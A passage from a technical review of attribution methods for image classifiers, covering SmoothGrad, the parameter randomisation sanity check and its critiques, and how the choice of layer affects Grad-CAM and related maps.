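| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 23.63 | 22.87 |

With very little noise, nearly all the copies fall in the same linear patch as the original image, so they have the same gradient and averaging changes little. With a lot of noise, the copies no longer resemble the photograph. With a moderate amount, the average covers many patches and the jumps between their gradients cancel out. Smoothing improved the score slightly less on ResNet152 than on DenseNet121, which Goh and colleagues attribute to residual networks having less shattered gradients before smoothing. Two networks are weak evidence for that explanation, particularly since DenseNets also have shortcut connections.

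Goh and colleagues then searched for the best noise level for each image. When they searched for the lowest deletion score, it fell to 19.55 on DenseNet121, as expected, since the search used the test itself. When they searched for the smoothest map instead, the maps became smoother than at any fixed level in their main comparison, but the deletion score worsened to 22.14, compared with about 21.2 at a fixed level of 0.3. On ResNet152, it went from about 20.8 to 22.52. Some smoothing helps on this test, but smoothing past a certain point makes the maps less faithful. In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results, too, steadier maps were hardly more accurate.

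Smoothing can also introduce noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies contain pixel values that no image can have. Black pixels are the extreme case, because half of all random changes make them darker than black. By the paper's measure, these copies account for up to 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map. The effect should be largest on MNIST, where most of each image is black.

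Averages are also sensitive to outliers. If five noisy copies give a pixel scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, the mean is 5 and the median is 1. Gan and colleagues therefore estimate the median, and test whether a pixel's score is reliably above a threshold. If its true median were at or below the threshold, each copy would have at most an even chance of exceeding it, so nine or more out of ten would do so at most about 1% of the time. Their maps were steadier than SmoothGrad's, and deletion and insertion scores for the original image changed only slightly.

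None of this addresses retraining noise. Averaging over copies of an image can't recover what other networks would have learned. On Imagenette with ResNet101, Woerl and colleagues got a ratio of 0.470 for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and 0.577 without it.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to put a number on the cost of smoothing. They compute the average spatial frequency of a map and define the explanation gap as

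gap = | average frequency of the gradient − average frequency of the method's map |

A large gap means the method has greatly changed the texture of the gradient. The table gives the results, multiplied by 10,000, for two small networks on Imagenette and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The smooth network replaces each ReLU with a curve with no corner.

| | Imagenette, ReLU | Imagenette, smooth | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
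|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency of the gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 |
| Gap: SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Gap: Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gap: Guided Backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Gap: Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 |

SmoothGrad changed the average frequency by 27% on the small ReLU network but by only 6% on ResNet50. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM differed most from the gradient, with an average frequency about half as high.

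The gap has serious problems as a measure of faithfulness, though. It treats the raw gradient as the truth, so the gradient always scores zero, even where it describes only a small local fluctuation. The gap also ignores where in the image the scores fall. Shifting a gradient map 50 pixels to the left, with the edges wrapped around, leaves its frequencies unchanged, so the gap is still zero even though the map now highlights the wrong part of the photograph. The gap measures how much processing a method has applied, but a separate test is needed to tell whether that processing removed noise or evidence.

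The results in the smooth network's column are more promising. Its gradient has about half the average frequency of the ReLU network's and needs no smoothing afterwards, so the map shows the network's actual gradient. However, the smoother networks can end up less accurate. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at 60% validation accuracy on Imagenette to keep the comparison fair, and when they let training continue, the ReLU network ended up more accurate than the smoother ones.

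## Do attribution maps depend on what a large network has learned?

The parameter randomisation test checks whether an attribution method produces nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the two maps nearly match, they can't be showing what the trained network learned. The test doesn't change the image, so it avoids the problems that blanked-out photographs cause for deletion tests.

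Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran it as follows:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same class.
3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

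A second version of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. A method passes if the similarity between its maps before and after randomisation drops. The measures of similarity were the rank correlation of the scores, with and without their signs, and, on ImageNet, two more: SSIM, which compares the averages, spread and pattern of small patches, and a comparison of the edges in the two maps. The similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was about zero on all four measures.

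### Which maps changed?

The researchers trained two small networks, a fully connected one and one with two convolutional layers, on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The large network was Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 stages.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's. The verdicts were broadly the same at both scales, except that the result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs. (A bug made the two failing methods look worse than they are. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that it had kept their maps identical even after randomisation reached the early layers. The failure in the later layers is real.)

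A map can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a single 3 × 3 filter w, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢ = sum of the filter weights at the positions around i where the ReLU is active

In a uniform area of an image, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter can therefore produce a neat outline of the object.

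The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks do no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Some methods gave similar maps anyway. This random-label test covered only MNIST and FashionMNIST, so it provides no evidence about ImageNet networks.

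### Black pixels and missing signs

An earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that trained and random networks produce similar maps in general. In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from how the group compared the maps.

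Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every one of them a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated. Without signs, the zeros share the lowest rank in both maps, and the rank correlation comes to

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.8, the formula gives 0.98, consistent with the earlier paper's value of nearly 1. When the attributions keep their signs, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and the correlation is 0, as Sundararajan and Taly measured. For a photograph with 1% black pixels, the formula gives 0.03, so this artefact is limited to the small scale.

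Ignoring the signs of attributions can also make maps from trained and randomized networks look similar. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation between the maps levelled off at about 0.4. Both maps contain the image as a factor, and multiplying a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers also gives maps that correlate at 0.42. Photographs should show the same effect, though its size will depend on how much their pixel values vary. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the correlations with and without signs.

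### How the later layers drop out

Guided Backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that change the rules of the backward pass. Another member is a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix Z with no negative entries, so the map is

Z₁Z₂ ⋯ Z_L v

where v selects the class. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices forgets what it started from. In a small example with two units per layer, each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit below it and 40% to the other. Let (1, 0) stand for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

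| Layers passed | Scores for "cat" | Scores for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.5008, 0.4992 | 0.4992, 0.5008 |

In general, the product approaches a matrix of the form cγᵀ, and

cγᵀv = (γᵀv) · c

The class and the later layers affect only the number γᵀv. Scaling the map for display removes that too.

Sixt and colleagues tested this in trained networks by sending pairs of random vectors back from the last layer and comparing their directions as they moved toward the input. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Depth makes the problem worse, but even on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the similarity for positive-only LRP exceeded 0.999999.

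In practice, the maps stop depending on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, positive-only LRP on VGG-16 gave almost the same map for either animal. The maps for the correct class and for a random class had an SSIM close to 1 with the failing methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest. RectGrad, which removes background gradients to make maps cleaner, was among the failures. (RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation clip the backward signal, so the proof doesn't cover them, but they failed the same experiments.)

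DeepLIFT passed because its rule lets positive and negative evidence mix. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT failed like the other methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different account, in which these maps show the input information that the network used, rather than scoring that information.

### How much should a faithful map change?

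Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) begin *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with conflicting results from two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on parameter randomisation. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the 30 highest-scored squares of each photograph and tracked the class probability, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three deep networks. The squares were the same size for every method, so mask shape doesn't explain the difference.

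This may be partly because the standard datasets have one class of object per image, as Sixt and colleagues note. A map that finds the object but ignores the class would do well on occlusion tests with such images, but it could not show why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

Binder and colleagues blame the randomisation test, for two reasons. One is that it rewards noise. SSIM for two patches A and B is

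SSIM = [ (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] · [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

where μ is a patch's average score, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the second factor tiny, so a method that returns random maps gets a nearly perfect result. Rank correlation has the same flaw.

To see the effect on real methods, let λ be the share of each map's variance that is signal, and r the correlation between the signals before and after randomisation. If the noise is unrelated, the maps correlate at

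λ · r

When r = 0.5, a clean map scores 0.5 and a map that is 80% noise scores 0.1. The noisy method looks much more sensitive to the weights, even though the signal changed by the same amount in both maps. Shattered gradients are a likely source of such noise in deep networks.

The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Take n_L strong activations, each at least K times as large as any of n_S weak ones, and feed both groups into a unit with random weights. If the strong group pushes the unit up, the chance that the weak group pushes it up even more is at most

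(1/π) · arctan( √(n_S/n_L) / K )

Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 in VGG-16. The LRP maps still highlighted the same faces and outlines, and a map of layer 12's summed activations showed similar structures.

Skip connections preserve even more. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its 1,000 logits strongly correlated with the old ones, so the attribution map should hardly have changed either. This matters mostly for the version of the test that randomises one layer at a time, because the cascading version randomises the output layer first, which immediately reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

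These arguments justify some similarity between maps after a network's weights are randomised, but not nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" when the weights have not been randomised.

### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Their smoothed test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. In the example above, averaging over 50 copies with unrelated noise would raise λ from 0.2 to 0.93 and the noisy method's correlation from 0.1 to 0.46.

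The real effect was smaller. Smoothing raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods and barely affected Guided Backpropagation, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Around nine-tenths of the gap remained, so the kind of noise that this averaging removes can't be its main cause.

They also randomised the layers in the reverse order, starting from the input. The maps from all methods changed more, including those from Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had hardly changed when randomisation started from the top. Hedström and colleagues consider this order more effective because it disrupts the whole forward pass. But Sixt and colleagues' theory also predicts this result. Maps that depend only on the early layers will change when those layers are randomised, so the larger changes don't show that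 these methods use the later layers.

The second test drops similarity altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy when all weights become random:

( ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network) ) / ξ(trained network)

A faithful map should become more disordered, which raises its entropy, while a method that always returns noise should show no increase. But entropy ignores position. If the scores of four pixels go from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the map has changed completely but its entropy has not, so the result is zero. On this test, Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on every network, and random maps usually ranked low but sometimes narrowly beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

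Hedström and colleagues then graded the tests themselves on whether their scores and rankings stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. A perfect test gets 1. They used four groups of attribution methods on each network, and the table shows averages over the groups.

| Dataset and network | Original test | Smoothed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
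| FashionMNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The entropy test is a clear improvement on MNIST digits, but on ImageNet photographs neither repair gains more than 0.02, which is within the typical spread between runs of about 0.05.

### What a pass is worth

Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all. Used that way, it no longer distinguishes between the methods, because the maps from every method Hedström and colleagues tried changed at least a little.

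Even a yes-or-no answer can depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, reports that one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation. Yet the patch rankings before and after were slightly negatively correlated, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and vary little. If the standard deviation of the scores is 20% of their mean, two unrelated maps reach about 0.96.

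The randomisation procedure also varies between papers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, while *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random, so a method that passes one test may not pass the other. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that scores take through the network instead of the finished maps. This comparison can distinguish trained from randomised networks even when their maps look alike.

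Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. Passing it can't establish faithfulness, because reversing the sign of every score leaves all the correlations between maps unchanged. If a method passes, its reversed version passes too, even though it presents evidence for a goldfish as evidence against it. The test could also miss the sign errors that Ancona and colleagues found on Inception v3.

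A map can pass the randomization test by reflecting the particular weights a network ended up with rather than what it learned. Gradient maps varied so much between Woerl and colleagues' training runs that replacing one trained network's weights with another's would be enough to pass. A better control would compare the trained network's maps with those of a second trained network and those of a random one, and count only the difference between the two similarities.

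## Which layer should be explained as networks get deeper?

An attribution method can score the pixels of an image, or it can score the activations of any layer between the pixels and the output. Gradient methods usually score the pixels. Grad-CAM usually scores the last convolutional layer, where its maps also changed relatively little when Woerl and colleagues retrained their networks. Choosing a layer cuts the network in two:

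f(x) = f_late(h), where h = f_early(x)

The method explains only f_late, the layers after the chosen one, and treats the chosen layer's activations h as the input. Scoring the pixels gives a full-resolution map, but the scores pass back through every layer and pick up noise. If the chosen layer is near the output, f_late has few layers, but the scores form a coarse grid that has to be stretched over the whole photograph.

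### What one cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers

ResNet-18's final grid has 49 scores for 50,176 pixels, one for each 32 × 32 block. Interpolating between the scores makes the heatmap look smooth but can't separate a bird's eye from its beak if both lie in the same block.

The activations in a cell also depend on pixels outside its block. The area that can influence a cell, called its receptive field, has a width of

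r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂⋯sₗ₋₁

pixels. The sum runs over the convolution and pooling layers, kₗ is the width of the layer's filter or window, and s is the step size of each layer before it. The table applies this to two ImageNet networks and to a small MNIST network with two 3 × 3 convolutions, a 2 × 2 pooling step between them, and two fully connected layers.

| Network | Last convolutional grid | Pixels under one cell | Receptive field | Layers with weights after the grid |
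|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 14 × 14 | 2 × 2 | 8 × 8 | 2 of 4 |
| VGG-16 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 196 × 196 | 3 of 16 |
| ResNet-18 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 435 × 435 | 1 of 18 |

In ResNet-18, a cell near the middle can respond to any pixel in the photograph, so stretching the grid over the image assumes that whatever a cell responds to lies roughly underneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust" but says it is roughly justified for convolutional networks because they keep information near the place it came from.

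The assumption can fail even if the scores on the grid are exactly right. Take an image of two pixels and a late layer of two cells, with h₁ = x₂, h₂ = 0 and f = h₁. If both pixels equal 1, the output is 1. A map of the late layer gives (1, 0), and stretched over the image it highlights the left pixel. A map of the input gives (0, 1), which is correct, because only the right pixel affects the output. (A filter whose only weight is off-centre shifts its input in just this way.)

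In a ResNet the scores on the final grid really are exact. The network averages each feature map over all positions and feeds the averages to a single linear layer. Class activation mapping, or CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, uses that layer's weights directly. As *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) sets out, the class score and the map are

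f = Σₖ wₖ · (average of Aᵏ) and map = Σₖ wₖAᵏ

so the average of the map is the class score, apart from a constant. Any error comes from stretching the map, because the calculation leaves out how the network got from the pixels to the grid.

*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, described a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability, because a fully faithful explanation would describe the entire model. It tested faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM's maps with occlusion maps, which measure the effect of changing pixels.

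### Four photographs in one image

Comparisons between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients usually apply the first at a late layer and the second at the input pixels, so they test the choice of layer along with the method. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) separated the two by running every method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer, a scheme called ML-Att. The original study covered VGG11 and ResNet18 on ImageNet, and the extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added VGG19, ResNet152 and three other networks.

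Each test image is a 2 × 2 grid of photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For the class of one photograph, the score is

L = positive attribution inside that photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map gets 1 and an even spread gets 0.25. The researchers computed 2,000 maps for each method in each of three settings:

- **GridPG**, an existing test, feeds the whole grid to the network. The four photographs show different classes, but any of them can affect any class score. If two of them show dogs of different breeds, a faithful map may highlight both.
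- **DiFull** sends each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own copy of the classifier. The other three photographs then can't affect the score at all, so any attribution that falls on them is wrong.
- **DiPart** also uses separate classifiers but runs the convolutions over the whole grid. Pixels just across a border can still have some influence.

In DiFull and DiPart, the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so a method that highlights everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it, will mark both.

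On GridPG, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored close to chance at the input but about as well as Grad-CAM at the final layer. Grad-CAM did badly at early layers, with a median score below 0.25 at VGG19's input. The extended study's layer-by-layer plots showed the same trend across all seven networks, with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improving steadily with depth and Grad-CAM scoring poorly until close to the end.

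The ranking was very different on DiFull. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were nearly perfect at every layer, but Grad-CAM at the final layer did worse than on GridPG because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Suppose each photograph occupies one cell of a feature map for "goldfish", with activations of 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 elsewhere. Only the top-left cell is connected to the classifier, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other three.

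| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map before multiplying the map by that average. As a result, it assigns importance to a fish in the image that had no effect on the output.

Near-perfect DiFull scores are weak evidence that gradient methods are faithful, because the gradient is zero wherever an input can't affect the output. Random numbers multiplied by the gradient would pass too. Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that faithful methods should pass but that can't confirm that the scores inside the right photograph are correct. In DiPart, gradient methods scored lower as the explained layer moved closer to the input, but pixels across the border do influence the output there, so some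 of the attribution that lowered their scores is correct.

LRP did well at all layers on GridPG, but this result depended on a setting that favours positive contributions. Adding a layer whose contributions cancel out did not change the DiFull network's outputs, but LRP then put nearly all of its attribution on photographs that had no effect on them.

### How much of the gap came from the layer?

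Nearly all of the GridPG gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients disappeared when both explained the final layer. Rao and colleagues published the localisation scores as plots, so an exact percentage isn't available.

For five of the seven networks, though, the agreement follows from algebra. Their final convolutional layer is followed only by averaging and one linear layer, so the gradient for feature map k is the same at every position, namely wₖ divided by the number of positions. Averaging the gradient over positions doesn't change it, and neither does integrating it from a baseline of zero. Grad-CAM, gradient times activation and Integrated Gradients therefore all give CAM's map, up to scale and the removal of negative scores. The agreement on VGG11 and VGG19 is more informative because these networks have several nonlinear layers after the final convolutional layer.

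Rao and colleagues also tried to close the gap between input-layer and final-layer explanations by blurring the input-layer maps of Integrated Gradients. The table shows the rank correlation, across test images, between the localisation scores of the blurred maps and those of final-layer Grad-CAM.

| Network | Input map, original | Input map, blurred |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
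| ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For VGG19 and ResNet152, these results come from a blur with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, the width of one cell in ResNet152's final grid. With a wider blur, the VGG19 input map beat final-layer Grad-CAM on GridPG, although it still explained all of the network's layers. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on VGG19 therefore seems to come from its coarseness, but blurring closed less of the gap on ResNet152.

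Blurring gradient times input helped much less on ResNet152, where it raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.18, than on VGG19, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.44. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres each layer's inputs on zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. A VGG19 with batch normalisation behaved like the ResNet, which supports their explanation.

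All of these localisation scores favour coarse maps. The target is a whole photograph, 224 pixels wide, and a map's score drops only when attribution leaks across a border, so blurring lowers it very little. A map that highlights the wrong end of the goldfish still scores 1. GridPG can show that final-layer maps highlight the right photograph, but choosing a layer for a medical scan may depend on differences of a few pixels.

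### Downsampling in VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, tested individual layers by removing pixels. The score at position (i, j) of a layer was

aᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

with the sign dropped and the map stretched to the size of the image. The test removed pixels from the lowest-scored upwards until the predicted class changed. A good map lets more of the image go first. As a control, each photograph went through the same test with maps of other photographs made by the same method.

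Among single layers in ResNet-50, the top two gave the best maps. With a map from one of these layers, the test could remove about 10% more of the image's signal (measured by its Euclidean norm) than with the control, while a gradient map of the pixels gained only about 2%. Averaging the top two layers worked best, and adding lower layers made the result slightly worse. In VGG-16, averaging all layers except the pixels gave the best map, with a gain of about 15%. A single late layer, the usual Grad-CAM choice, wasn't the best option in either network.

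The networks also differed at their downsampling steps. With the control maps, the test removed about 10% of the signal in VGG-16, whichever layer the maps came from. In ResNet-50, the amount changed each time the grid shrank, from 112 × 112 to 56, 28, 14 and then 7 cells across, and was usually lowest just before a downsampling step. Grabska-Barwińska suspects the networks differ because VGG-16 shrinks its grids by max-pooling, while ResNet-50 mostly uses strided convolutions, which caused the checkerboards that Herdt and colleagues described.

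The control maps belong to other photographs, so these steps measure how much a map's texture disrupts the network, not how well the map locates the evidence. The study recommends max-pooling for interpretability, but the two networks differ in depth, skip connections and batch normalisation as well as pooling. Muzellec and colleagues found that max-pooling roughens gradients too, so the recommendation needs a test in which only the pooling changes.

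The resizing method also matters. In VGG-16, replacing bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells in both directions, with a linear resize halved the measured advantage over the control.

Other researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of late layers without their coarseness. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, combine early and late layers into one high-resolution map, which they report is competitive on insertion and deletion. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) reports that Grad-CAM gets much worse as the chosen layer moves away from the output. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, declines less, and the paper's own method, FG-CAM, barely changes. Grad-CAM's decline makes sense because it uses one average gradient per feature map. That is enough at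 the end of a ResNet, but an early filter for vertical edges may count toward "goldfish" in one part of the picture and against it in another.

### A simpler model that reads a hidden layer

Explanations that come from a second model also tend to use layers near the output. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) presents FLINT, a system that trains a classifier together with an interpreter. The interpreter takes one or more of the classifier's hidden layers as input, turns them into a small set of features and predicts the class from a weighted sum of these features. Its fidelity is the share of images on which it predicts the same class as the classifier.

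They varied the hidden layer for a ResNet18 on ten classes of sketches from QuickDraw:

| Layer the interpreter reads | Classifier accuracy | Fidelity | Error in reconstructing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th convolution | 85.2% | 78.0% | 0.074 |
| 13th convolution | 85.6% | 85.6% | 0.073 |
| 16th convolution | 86.5% | 96.0% | 0.081 |

Fidelity rose by 18 points between the 9th and 16th convolutions. But an interpreter that read the logits could reach 100% fidelity and explain nothing, so high fidelity near the output partly reflects how little is left to explain. Parekh and colleagues had this problem when they used the output of the network's last block. Each feature responded to a single class, and only one was active for any image, so the features did little more than restate the predicted class. For their main ResNet experiments, they used the two blocks before the last one instead.

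However, reconstruction error was highest for the layer nearest the output. This error measures how much a decoder's redrawing of the sketch from the interpreter's features differs from the original, so the late features held less information about the sketch. Each row comes from a new classifier trained together with its interpreter, and the differences may be smaller or larger for a network that is already fixed.

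### Can any layer explain the output?

Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that no layer gives better explanations than another. They say maps from early layers still account for the output, but look poor because the network has only begun to extract features there. People prefer maps from late layers, in their view, because late features are closer to human concepts.

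Cui and Fan argue that multiplying activations by gradients implicitly compares each activation with zero, but there may be no image for which the activation is zero. For example, if h = 2x + 1 and f = 3h for a pixel value x between 0 (black) and 1, the output at x = 1 is 9, and gradient times activation credits all 9 to h. But a black pixel already gives h = 1 and f = 3, so raising the pixel from 0 to 1 adds only 6. Cui and Fan therefore use a black image's activations at the chosen layer as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

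Each map is judged by its attribution error, the difference between the sum of its scores and the change in output it is supposed to explain. The table gives this error for the class score of a VGG network on 5,000 ImageNet images. Stage 5 is closest to the output.

| Stage | LayerCAM | LayerCAM with negative gradients | Cui and Fan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287.67 | 9.28 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 164.09 | 8.11 | 0.10 |
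| 3 | 91.09 | 7.32 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 45.23 | 5.97 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 17.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The claim that any layer will do is based on their method's small error at every stage. But Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness by definition, so the remaining error mostly reflects how accurately 256 steps approximate the integral. It doesn't measure whether the scores are in the right places, since moving all of a map's attribution to one corner would leave both the sum and the error unchanged.

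Grabska-Barwińska's results also count against using completeness to judge maps. In the original ResNet-50, the scores at many layers added up to a negative number for a photograph of a gazelle, although the class score was 18.3. The difference came from the constant offsets in later layers. Retraining the network without offsets preserved over 99% of its performance, and the scores at every layer then added up to the new class score of 20.2. Signed maps from the middle layers improved, but the best maps, which came from the top two layers, did not.

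Cui and Fan wouldn't accept this evidence, because they reject tests that remove pixels. They compare the problem to crediting parents for a child. Without the father there would be no child, so a removal test gives him all the credit, and it does the same for the mother. This objection is sound for any output that depends on two features together. But the two-pixel example doesn't depend on a removal test. Its late map and input map both have an attribution error of zero, yet the late map highlights the wrong pixel when stretched over the image.

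Cui and Fan are right that any layer's activations can account for the output, but some layers may be better than others at showing where in the photograph the evidence was. Their advice is also less radical than their principle, since they recommend deep features for explaining what the whole model extracted from an image.

The principle holds only if all of the information passes through the chosen layer. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) tested about 20 layers in each of four networks that outline or locate objects. The faithfulness results varied strongly from layer to layer because shortcut connections carried information around some layers. In a ResNet, a block's shortcut bypasses the layers inside the block, so only the output of the whole block includes what the shortcut carried.

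### Two convolutions, or a transformer

The choice of layer matters much less for the small MNIST network in the first table. Each cell in the final convolutional map covers 2 × 2 pixels and depends on a region of only 8 × 8, so stretching the map to image size can't place evidence far from the pixels it came from. Half of the layers with weights, including a nonlinear one, come after this map, so it explains a good part of the network. Parekh and colleagues used the final convolution of their small digit network without the collapse they saw in the ResNet.

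The choice of layer starts to matter well before ImageNet scale. Rao and colleagues repeated their tests on CIFAR-10 with a VGG11 cut down to six convolutional layers, because the full network's final grid would have been too small to explain. The shortened network's final grid was still only 4 × 4. The methods behaved much as they had on ImageNet, localising poorly at the input and better at the final layer. A finding about Grad-CAM on a two-layer digit network therefore may not apply even to a six-layer one.

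In vision transformers, late layers give maps as fine as early ones, which weakens the usual reason for avoiding them. A standard model represents each patch of 16 × 16 pixels by a vector called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives a 14 × 14 grid of tokens, which stays the same size in every layer. But attention lets any token collect information from any patch, even in the first layer, so a token's position is a less reliable guide to where its information came from.

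The last layer can also be useless. Many vision transformers add a class token and predict the class from that token alone. The patch tokens output by the final block then have no effect on the prediction, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM returns an empty map. Users have to apply Grad-CAM at the input of that block or earlier, where the patch tokens can still influence the class token.

Researchers apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers in different ways, and many papers don't describe how. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to these networks. It found that researchers often treated the method as a trivial extension of the convolutional version, although they had to choose which features to use, how to handle the tokens and how to turn them back into an image. Unless a paper reports these choices, other researchers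 may be unable to reproduce its heatmaps.

Cui and Fan compared two layers at equal resolution in DETR, an object detector that passes ResNet features through a transformer encoder without changing the grid size. On 1,194 photographs, the attribution error for class scores fell from 2.66 with the ResNet features to 0.50 with the encoder's, and the example maps fitted the objects better. Resolution can't explain that improvement. But the encoder had already mixed information between positions. Its maps therefore show which tokens held the evidence at that point, and that evidence may have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

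Rao and colleagues left transformers for future work. Their DiFull test could be adapted fairly easily by sending the four photographs through the transformer separately, but this would prevent the mixing between photographs that makes maps from late layers doubtful. A more useful test would let attention run across the whole grid, then change one photograph at a time and check whether the output changes as much as that photograph's share of the map predicts.

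## How many features does an explanation need as networks and datasets grow?

Explanations at the same layer can score different numbers of features. At the input, the features are pixels or superpixels, and a larger image has more pixels. In a hidden layer, they are extracted from the activations, such as channels, clusters or other recurring patterns, and whoever builds the explanation chooses how many to use.

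### Why photographs need superpixels

The linear model behind LIME and KernelSHAP has d + 1 unknowns for d features, so with fewer partly blanked images than that, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. With more of these samples, the scores still contain sampling error. If a coin flip decides whether each feature stays, the standard error of a score is about

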